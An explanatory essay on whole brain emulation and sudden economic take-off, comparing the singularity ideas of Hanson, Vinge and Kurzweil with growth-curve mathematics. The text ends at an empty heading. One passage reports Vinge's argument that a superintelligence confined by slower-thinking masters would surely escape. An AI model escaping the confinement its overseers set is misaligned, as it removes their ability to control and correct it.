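# Whole brain emulation as a route to sudden technological take-off

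## What is whole brain emulation, and what counts as a sudden take-off?

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a mind into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that behaves as the brain did. A running copy of such a model is an emulation, or an "em" to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about the idea since the early 1990s. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The prospect interests economists because an emulation of a skilled worker would itself be a skilled worker, and copying software costs very little. Hanson and some others expect the first working human emulations to cause a sudden jump in the pace of economic and technical change, and they call that jump a technological singularity.

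*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counts nine meanings of the term in the literature. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used it mainly for a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for a stage in a long acceleration of technology. Hanson uses it in a more economic sense, for a sharp break from earlier trends followed by much faster growth.

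### Scan, translate, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, divides the task of emulating a brain into three steps.

Emulation would begin with a brain scan. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image every piece, keeping track of how the fibres connect across the cuts. Most of the workshop's participants thought the scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres across or less. Electron microscopes could achieve this resolution in 2008, but their images reveal little about the tissue's chemical state. The roadmap assumes that the scan destroys the brain, since scanning a living one at this resolution looks much harder.

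Next, software has to translate the images into a model. It corrects distortions and fills gaps, traces each neuron, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and identifies each neuron's type. Then it assigns numbers to these parts, such as how strongly a synapse acts on the next cell. The result is a list of parts, each with a mathematical rule for how its state changes in response to its neighbours.

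Finally, a computer runs the model by repeatedly applying those rules to all the parts. This requires a lot of memory and processing power, and fast connections between processors. It also requires a simulated or robotic body and an environment for the body to act in.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from abstract modules of thought to quantum interactions. The consensus at the workshop was that levels four to six would be detailed enough. These run from networks of firing neurons, through the electrical currents in their membranes, down to the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Whole brain emulation depends on what the roadmap calls scale separation, which means that below some level, the details stop affecting the behaviour above it. Computers have this property, so one can reproduce what an old machine did by tracking its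 bits, without tracking the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if brains do too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

### Porting a program nobody understands

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, uses a comparison from programming to explain how someone could build a working mind without a theory of how minds work. Programmers who want to run an old program on a new kind of machine can write a new version from scratch, but they must then understand what the program does and how. Or they can port it, converting the existing code piece by piece, and need to know only the language the code is in. Designing artificial intelligence is like writing from scratch, while emulation is like porting, where the "language" is the behaviour of small brain units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells.

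Sandberg and Bostrom make much the same distinction between knowing how a patch of cortex is organised and responds to signals, and knowing why it is organised that way. In principle, researchers could have complete knowledge of the first kind and still have no idea how the parts together produce intelligence.

Emulating a brain is a little harder than the comparison with porting software suggests, because a programmer usually has a manual for the language, whereas neuroscientists would have to write theirs. In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that good models of every type of neuron part might take longer to arrive than the scanners or the computers. Sandberg and Bostrom add that builders would need some functional understanding to recognise which data matter and to test whether the result behaves properly. A nearly correct emulation may also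 be useless. Hanson expected models that weren't quite good enough, for instance ones that mishandled the hormonal regulation of emotion, to go mad. Builders would therefore need to know a lot of cell biology, even if they didn't need a theory of intelligence.

### Why behaviour is enough

It is hard to say whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original, but the economic argument does not depend on either answer.

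The roadmap's levels of success help to show why. The lower levels are a complete scan and a database of parts. Higher levels are models that show the activity typical of a human brain, and then models that resemble one individual's brain more than anyone else's. At the top level, Sandberg and Bostrom put three separate achievements: an emulation that can fill a social role, such as doing all the tasks of a normally human job; one that has subjective experience; and one that counts as a continuation of the original person. A take-off requires only that emulations can do the job, because an emulation can draft a contract for a client whether or not it feels anything. Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation up to the social-role level does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions.

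Still, what people believe about these questions could affect events. Someone who thinks that a destructive scan is death will not volunteer for one. Hanson's argument holds even if many people refuse, because a few willing and capable people could be copied to supply as many workers as anyone wanted. Law is a bigger problem for the argument. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that his main economic conclusions hold whether machine workers are slaves, debtors or free, but a well-enforced ban on copying would stop the process. He considered that possibility in 1994 and thought that, without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay copying until some country allowed it. That political judgement is less secure than the point about behaviour.

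The claim examined here is that working emulations would cause a sudden take-off by turning skilled labour into something that factories can make. Human labour is the scarce input in almost everything an economy produces, and raising and training more workers takes decades. Each copy of an emulation would start work already trained, would cost little more than the hardware it runs on, and, on better hardware, could think faster than a person. Once emulations could do most jobs at a competitive price, the workforce could grow as quickly as people can build computers, and the rate of economic and technical change would rise abruptly to an unprecedented level.

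### Three shapes of growth

"Abruptly" needs a more exact definition, because at least three different curves are called explosive growth. Let X be the size of the economy and t the time in years.

Under steady exponential growth the economy grows by the same proportion every year:

X(t) = X₀ e^(t/τ)

Here X₀ is the starting size and τ is the time constant, the time X takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718). The more familiar doubling time is τ times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693τ.

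Another possibility is exponential growth whose time constant suddenly drops at some date T:

X(t) = X₀ e^(t/τ₁) before T, and X(t) = X(T) e^((t−T)/τ₂) after it, with τ₂ much smaller than τ₁

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes economic history as having roughly this shape. One version of its model replaces the clean switch with a sum of exponentials, in which a small, fast-growing sector expands unnoticed inside a large, slow-growing one until it becomes the larger of the two.

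Some figures make the drop concrete. Hanson put the doubling time of the present world economy at about 15 years. Dividing by 0.693 gives a time constant of about 21.6 years, or growth of a little under 5 per cent a year. Now let the doubling time fall to one month, which is 0.083 years. The time constant becomes about 0.12 years, or 44 days, and the economy multiplies by about 4,000 in a year. A thousandfold expansion that would have taken 150 years takes ten months. (A month is at the slow end of the range Hanson gave in IEEE Spectrum, a week to a month. He derived the range from past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, but those factors applied to 15 years actually give about three weeks to three months, so the one-month figure is the safer one to carry forward.)

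The remaining curve is hyperbolic. It arises when the growth rate itself rises with the size of the thing that is growing:

dX/dt = kX^r, with r greater than 1

The left side is the speed at which X increases, and k is a constant. If r equals 1, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth, and if r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Take r = 2, where the solution is

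X(t) = X₀ / (1 − t/t*)

and start from today's growth rate. The first doubling takes 10.8 years, the next 5.4, the next 2.7, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 21.6 years before the date t*, when the denominator reaches zero. The date is very sensitive to r. With r = 1.1 and the same starting rate, it lies 216 years away.

Only the hyperbolic curve has a mathematical singularity, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines as a vertical asymptote, meaning a date before which the quantity exceeds every finite level. A steady exponential stays finite at every date, and so does an exponential whose time constant drops at T. The latter bends sharply at T, and ten years of monthly doubling would multiply X by about 10^36, which is absurd for any physical economy but still finite. Growth can be faster than any exponential and still have no asymptote. The same paper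 gives the example dA/dt = A log A, where A is the capability of an AI system. Its solution is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but it stays finite at every date.

Sandberg included infinite progress among his nine meanings of "singularity", but remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complained that the word leads critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. A model in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date can still describe a period of history well, until some factor it neglects, such as a shortage of resources, changes the trend before that date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* finds that population and economic growth both point to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, and interprets the date as a transition to a different kind of behaviour. Such fits do badly if taken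 literally, since the best hyperbola Hanson could fit to world output since two million B.C. reaches infinity in 2004.

Hanson's version of the emulation argument requires only a drop in the time constant, so the objection that nothing grows to infinity does not apply. A more relevant objection is that monthly doubling must also run into limits, and quite soon. Hanson can accept this, provided the fast period lasts long enough to transform the economy.

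### How short is sudden?

An economy's new growth rate doesn't determine how long the transition to it takes. An economy could take forty years to move from a 15-year doubling time to a one-month one, and nobody living through the early decades would call the change sudden. The usual terms for the length of the transition come from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts take-offs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

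Cotton-Barratt and Ord divide the scale differently from Bostrom, counting a take-off of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow. Bostrom would class both a six-month and a three-year transition as moderate, while they would class the first as fast and the second as slow.

They also allow a second endpoint for a take-off, which is a world where artificial intelligences do almost all economically productive work. This suits emulation better than Bostrom's endpoint, because a population of emulations could reach it without including any mind smarter than the people who were scanned, while the take-off would still be incomplete under Bostrom's definition.

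For practical purposes, a take-off is sudden if it is short compared with the time society needs to respond. By that test, a moderate take-off in Bostrom's sense may well be sudden, since months are little time to rewrite labour law or retrain a workforce. The relevant time is calendar time as people with ordinary brains experience it, which emulations might experience very differently. In one of his 1994 examples, Hanson imagined uploads running about 260 times faster than humans. At that speed, an upload would experience nearly 22 years in a calendar month.

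## What did Vinge mean by the singularity?

As far as Vinge knew, the mathematician John von Neumann was the first to use "singularity" for technological change. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how fast technology and ways of living were changing. The acceleration seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and Ulam did not mention greater-than-human minds in his account.

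Vinge himself first used the term on a panel in 1982. He thought that things would be different very soon after a machine matched human intelligence, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He described the idea in a short column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the main passage. In it he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and complained that a science fiction writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

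Vinge and von Neumann both expected a future that people could not picture, but for different reasons. Vinge expected it because he thought technology would create something smarter than a human. This difference matters for emulation because a copied brain is no smarter than the original.

### The argument of 1993

The full argument came ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). A lightly revised version has the shorter title *Technological Singularity*. The argument goes roughly like this:

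1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades, and if it continues to do so it will match the raw power of the human brain.
2. Some time after that, probably following many false starts with the software, someone will build a machine mind equal to a human one.
3. If human equivalence is possible at all, there is "little doubt" that people can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards.
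4. Progress driven by greater-than-human minds will be much faster, and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time. (Vinge credits this loop to the statistician I. J. Good.)
5. The result will be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, so the models people now use to think about the future will fail.

Vinge supports the fourth step with an analogy. Natural selection tries out solutions by letting animals live or die. Humans can try them out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran the same sort of simulation at much higher speeds would bring another such gain. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it gives no figure for how much. Vinge says he can offer only analogies for what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two,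 after the event.

He was more definite about the date, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for thirty years. The range fits the expert opinion he cites. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, and that the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge accepted that if they were right, the singularity might never happen, because hardware would stop improving first if nobody could automate the design work needed to push it further.

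Vinge named four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". The links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. And biologists might find ways to improve natural human intellect.

Vinge did not list scanning a brain and copying it into software, but one of his arguments comes close to the case for it. He thought that intelligence amplification, his term for the routes that build on people, would probably be much easier than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Emulation relies on the same fact, though it only reproduces the mind it starts with, whereas amplification adds to it.

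### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind while discussing whether people could safely confine a superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He uses the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of superiority, which consists only in thinking faster.

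A mind running at a million times human speed would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a calendar week. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Hanson similarly worried in 1994 that uploads might go crazy, or become less and less able to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At his example speed of 260 times human, an upload would experience a thousand years in just under four calendar years. He thought owners could cope by going back to copies saved at a younger age.

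Strong superhumanity is harder to define, and Vinge admits that he cannot say precisely what it would be like. It would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would ever add up to a human insight. Presumably it would not, because extra time would not give the dog the mental abilities it lacks.

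The example is persuasive about dogs, but it doesn't show that humans are in the same position. People have writing, mathematics and institutions, and can accumulate insights over centuries, which dogs cannot. A thousand years of human thought took Europe from the early Middle Ages to quantum mechanics, with much the same brains throughout. Vinge's original text, but not the revised version, also says in an aside that "we might see something different" if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast. This concession is significant because a brain in software is in principle much easier to rewire than one in a skull.

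### Would emulation count?

A working emulation would not by itself be a singularity under Vinge's 1993 wording. He writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also says that the best guesses about the world afterwards come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and a fast copy of a person is only weakly superhuman. His later definitions are stricter. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) defines the event as the creation of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", or the transformation of people into them. A fast copy of a person would surpass the original only in speed.

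Vinge discussed emulation directly in 1998, in a debate that Hanson organised. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity, and Vinge replied to the thirteen who did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about radical future technology. During the debate, Hanson remarked that Vinge had disavowed a scenario of Bostrom's that involved uploading. Vinge answered that he did not think he had written it off. His message is among the fifteen posts collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

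He wrote there that uploading has a special virtue because it "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments". In its most conservative form, however, it gives only weak superhumanity, which comes from a higher clock rate. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would not take them beyond what the original blueprint allowed. But "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist". A person who does a year's thinking in a day and a half looks superhuman to others.

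There are two ways to get from this to a yes. One is to treat emulation as the trigger. If better minds follow soon after human-equivalent ones, as in the third step of the 1993 argument, then it shouldn't matter whether the human-equivalent ones were designed or copied. However, the philosopher Max More challenged this step in 1998. He found human-level AI plausible but thought superintelligence was a much more remote prospect. Vinge replied that most people he met had the opposite doubt, and described how progress might stall before machines reached the human level, which doesn't answer More. The step is also less secure for emulation than for designed AI, because the people who port a brain need not know why it works, and so may have little idea how to improve it. They would need to learn the clever rewiring that Vinge mentioned in his aside about the dog. A large staff of fast emulated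 neuroscientists might work it out quickly, but that claim needs its own argument.

The other way is to point to what Vinge says the new era would contain. He asks what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when self-awareness can grow or shrink to suit the problem, and he calls these essential features of strong superhumanity and of the singularity. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, he imagines a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them of superhuman power. Large minds form in it to work on some very hard problem and later break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. Emulations could do some of this from the start, since anyone with the file and the hardware can copy a whole mind. But merging two copies that have spent a year apart would require knowing how a brain stores that year's experience, and a method that works by blindly copying small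 parts does not provide this knowledge. Nor does it provide the knowledge needed to copy pieces of a mind, or to connect minds by links much faster than speech.

In his replies, Vinge described a milder form of superhumanity that suits emulation better. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to think it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might not be much deeper than a human. This part would sit on top of an enormous internal organisation and would seem to have extraordinarily good intuition. A well-run firm of a million emulations under one emulated director might fit that description fairly well.

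If a firm of emulations might qualify because of its organisation, so might an ordinary large company. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate, made this point, writing that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and that a human chief executive already makes decisions that rest on superhuman amounts of earlier processing. If organisation is enough, the singularity has already happened or is happening now. Vinge could avoid this conclusion by requiring greater-than-human minds within the organisation, but that would exclude the firm of emulations too.

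The question of definition reflects a disagreement between Vinge and Hanson about what limits progress. Vinge expected that without superhuman minds, tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. On that view, a billion extra workers of human ability would not help much, because the quality of the minds is what limits progress. Hanson's case for a sudden take-off needs only more human-level workers, available quickly and cheaply. Sullivan's example favours Hanson, since organised groups do build things that no member could understand alone, but it doesn't settle how far this can go. Emulation could therefore transform the economy without being a singularity in Vinge's sense, and it might or might not lead to one.

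### Can anyone foresee the aftermath?

Vinge has stated his claim about foresight in stronger and weaker forms. He told the journalist Kevin Kelly, in a remark reproduced by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2007 he compared our grasp of later events to a flatworm's grasp of opera. His 1998 replies are more careful and reduce the idea to two claims. The first is that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and the second is that it would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also explained that he had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, and he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

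Several participants attacked the strong form. The programmer Hal Finney considered the popular comparison that superhumans would be to us as we are to insects. He observed that insects predict people well enough in the respects that concern them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people. So people might predict some things about superhumans, at the level of detail people can handle, without understanding most of what superhumans think.

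Hanson objected that understanding doesn't decline evenly with intelligence. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand human affairs because it cannot form abstract ideas at all, whereas a creature that can form them should be able to understand a greater mind in general terms, if perhaps slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it this way. Vinge conceded that he had only intuitions, and no "killer argument", against Hanson's reasoning. He still leaned towards the strong claim, but defended only the mild one as very credible. In response to the request that he rebuke fans, he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

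Hanson had made a bolder claim about emulation in particular four years earlier. He thought most attempts to look far ahead fade into what he called a fog of possibilities, because so many other changes may come first. He considered uploading an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog", because the minds would be familiar. If people learn to copy brains before they understand them, they will be unable to redesign them much, so the first uploads will have ordinary human motives and abilities. They will also still have to work for a living, because brains, bodies and energy cost something. Hanson proposed to apply standard economics to them, since it already describes creatures with human motives who face scarcity.

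This argument is clever because the ignorance that makes emulation attractive as a method also makes its results predictable. Economists may be able to predict a good deal about wages and the number of uploads, but much less about how people would behave if they could meet their own copies. Hanson himself expected that uploads would need richer concepts of identity and perhaps new political institutions. The predictions also assume human motives, and that assumption will no longer hold once someone learns to alter emulated minds substantially.

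Vinge could accept nearly all of this, because his claim is about strong superhumanity, which Hanson's first uploads don't have. They would still disagree about how long the familiar period would last and whether it would matter.

Hanson also questioned the speed of Vinge's transition. In a message to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion years, and that he had not supported this with analysis. If faster processors mean faster progress, Hanson objected, it is odd that progress sped up so much over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain's clock speed stayed the same. He found it just as odd that computers became so much faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney suggested that computers had done too small a share of all thinking to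 have much effect. Hanson replied that even if total computing power determined the pace of growth, and kept increasing at its current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

The same objection applies to any argument that emulations would speed up growth simply because they think fast, but not to arguments based on how many emulations there would be.

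The exchange ended in some frustration. Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. That is a fair summary of the two-point version Vinge defended in 1998, which includes no claim about speed, but it is a little unfair to his 1993 essay, which gives reasons to expect the changes to come fast.

### What Vinge said later

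Vinge annotated his essay in 2003, and a 2013 anthology reprinted it with the notes as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013). He still thought the range from 2005 to 2030 reasonable. He also distinguished a hard take-off, which takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one, which takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He had said in 1998 that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. An emulation transition of a year or two would fall between his two categories.

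The notes also give what he had come to see as the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that people may never learn to organise software well enough to use the hardware. He put it as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". If H is the effectiveness of the hardware and E the greatest effectiveness that software running on it can reach, then

E = k log H

where k is a constant. Suppose that H doubles every two years. Each doubling then adds the same fixed amount, k log 2, to E, so exponential progress in hardware produces only steady, linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. But he took the worry seriously, and in September 1998 he had ranked the failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, after a very hard take-off from networks of many small processors.

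Emulation is one possible way around this obstacle, because evolution has already produced the most difficult software. Engineers would still need large programs to turn scans into working models. They would also gain nothing if the minority at the 1992 workshop was right about how much a single neuron computes.

Vinge never gave emulation a large role. The talk notes of Vinge (2010) again list four paths: AI, intelligence amplification, computer networks combined with humanity, and "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He mentions mind uploads separately, as one of the human-centred possibilities that enthusiasts had concentrated on for twenty years. He calls these possibilities interesting but only part of the range. He stands by his predicted dates and still thinks the singularity is the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future. He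 says that people still know no more about what the world would be like after it.

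## What did Kurzweil mean by the singularity?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period when technology will change so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". His definition is based on the pace of change, whereas Vinge's requires minds greater than human ones. Kurzweil's account includes superhuman minds, but as one stage in an acceleration that he traces back to the first living cells.

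### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, the methods from one stage help create the next, so the process speeds up. For example, engineers design new chips on computers built from the previous ones. In a second feedback, people spend more on developing a technology as it gives better value, and Kurzweil expects this to raise the growth rate itself. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

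He applies the law to two very different quantities. One is the rate of "paradigm shift", meaning how often people replace their basic technical methods, which he says doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Steady doubling every ten years gives a little under 15,000, but the difference hardly matters for a quantity with no agreed unit.)

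Kurzweil measured progress in computing by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. He plotted this for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His points curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001.

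He explains the upward curve with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N total spending on computing. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people do:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

If N is constant, W and V grow exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially, as e^(bt), the solution is

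W(t) = W₀ exp[(k/b)(e^(bt) − 1)], where k = c₁c₂

Kurzweil's equations give the doubly exponential growth he claims, although the solution he prints simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower. The model assumes that twice as much computing always adds twice as much knowledge. If good ideas get harder to find, the growth rate may rise more slowly or not at all.

The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data is

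calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve's doubling time is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Nothing special happens to the curve in 2045, so Kurzweil must have based the date on something else.

### How he reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's account of the singularity relies on a comparison with human brains. In 2001 he estimated the capacity of one brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His 2005 book rounds this to 10^16, which gives ten billion people a combined capacity of 10^26 calculations per second.

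AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing. That buys 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new hardware will match all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26, and a year's new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
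4. The change in the early 2030s will not be profound enough to count as the singularity, but the change in the mid-2040s will be.

AI Impacts finds no reason for the fourth step. A factor of a billion might serve as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should surely have happened, but it is unclear why matching all of humanity every year would not already be disruptive. The choice of threshold accounts for more than a decade of the forecast. Errors in the brain estimate matter less, since a tenfold error moves a date in the 2040s by only a little over two years if the fitted curve holds.

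Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that people conversing with it could not tell it from a human. He accepted that this would take software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of neuroscience databases were doubling about once a year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never compares, in years, the pace of this work with that of hardware. Doubling the data about the brain also does not necessarily double our understanding of it.

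Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 and 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again gives 2029 for human-level AI and again expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, quotes his forecast that by 2045 merging with machines will multiply people's effective intelligence "a billion fold". It also quotes his 2029 claim, that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". This is much more than passing a conversation test, so his forecast for 2029 has become more ambitious.

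### Three uses for a brain

Kurzweil has three separate uses for the brain, and only one of them is whole brain emulation.

Brain scanning matters most to Kurzweil's timetable as a source of design principles. Researchers would scan brains, work out what each region computes, and build software that does the same thing more efficiently. They would not need to copy every connection, because brain regions are full of repeated patterns. Kurzweil estimates that the genome holds only about 100 million bytes of non-redundant information about the brain's initial design, roughly the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. His main example is a model by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, which reproduces several stages of human hearing and can locate and identify sounds in real time. Software built this way would be designed AI rather than an emulation, even though its design principles came from the brain.

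Kurzweil also wants to join living brains to machines. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* gives his forecast that neural implants would improve people's senses, memory and thinking in the 2020s. Later, billions of robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The machine part of a person's mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would eventually do most of the person's thinking. Kurzweil can therefore call the result a human civilisation, and this merger is close to what Vinge called intelligence amplification.

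The remaining use is uploading a particular person, which Kurzweil calls more controversial than scanning brains to learn from them. In 2001 he also expected it to be less common. The method resembles the one in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, and like Hanson, Kurzweil thinks it can work even if nobody understands the brain's higher-level processes. He expected complete maps of a human brain by the third decade of this century, but more than half of that decade has passed and nobody has made one.

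Kurzweil's two estimates of the computing power required differ because these projects copy different things. A functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does by whatever method takes the least computation, needs about 10^16 calculations per second. Simulating the irregular behaviour of every synapse and every neuron branch needs about 10^19. An engineer building a good hearing system can replace a million neurons with an efficient algorithm, but this isn't safe when the goal is to preserve a person's memories, which may lie in the details the algorithm leaves out. On Kurzweil's curve, the extra factor of a thousand adds less than nine years, since $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second around the end of 2022 and 10^19 in 2031.

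### Part of the curve or a break in it?

Kurzweil writes that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". The singularity is the part of the growth curve that looks vertical to people with unenhanced brains. He sometimes places it just beyond the "knee of the curve", but an exponential has no knee, and the apparent bend moves to a different date when the graph's vertical scale changes. The singularity can therefore be dated only relative to an observer's ability to keep up with the growth.

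In Kurzweil's account, emulation is one of many things that cheap computing and good scanners make possible, and it does not cause the acceleration. He expects designed AI to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, before the tiny robots he considers the most practical brain scanners become feasible around 2030. If emulation turned out to be impossible, he would lose one route to immortality but would not have to change either of his predicted dates.

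Even machine intelligence has a different role in Kurzweil's argument than in Vinge's. Critics told Kurzweil that progress could not keep accelerating because people would be unable to keep up. He replied that machines will take over the work, so the trend can continue. He imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who he says would produce a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone gives this result, and equally fast emulations of ordinary scientists could achieve it too if science required only thinking. Kurzweil presents the arrival of such workers as what the existing trend would lead us to expect, while Hanson would call it a break with everything before it.

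If Kurzweil is right, growth should speed up for decades before the singularity, and economists should be able to see this in their data. Growth could instead stay ordinary until a sudden break, if the break comes from emulations becoming cheap enough to compete for jobs. This could happen even if the price of computing falls smoothly, because the price can still reach the point where a machine costs less than a worker's wage.

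### Milestones chosen from the present

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration across all of history is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line.

Critics reply that he chose the milestones, and the choices do look odd. The chart treats the 14 years from the personal computer to the Web as the same kind of interval as the two billion years from the first life to complex cells. Kurzweil answers that the trend does not depend on his choices. He combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into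 28 clusters, and the trend remained.

This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but all the lists share a worse problem. Because they stop at the present, an event a million years ago must have its successor within the next million years, so no point on the chart can show a gap longer than the event's age. People also know and care more about recent events. Suppose an author picks about as many milestones from the last hundred years as from the 900 years before, and as many again from the 9,000 years before that. The gaps will then be proportional to the events' ages, and the chart will show a straight line whatever the true pace of change was. The two intervals mentioned earlier are both roughly half as long as the time since they began. Taken literally, such a line has infinitely many events piling up at the moment somebody draws it, and a historian with the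 same habits in 1900 would have found the pile-up in 1900.

Technology clearly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the chart can't establish how much faster, and it doesn't support the claim that the rate of change doubles every decade. The computing data are much better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what was important.

### When technologies slow down

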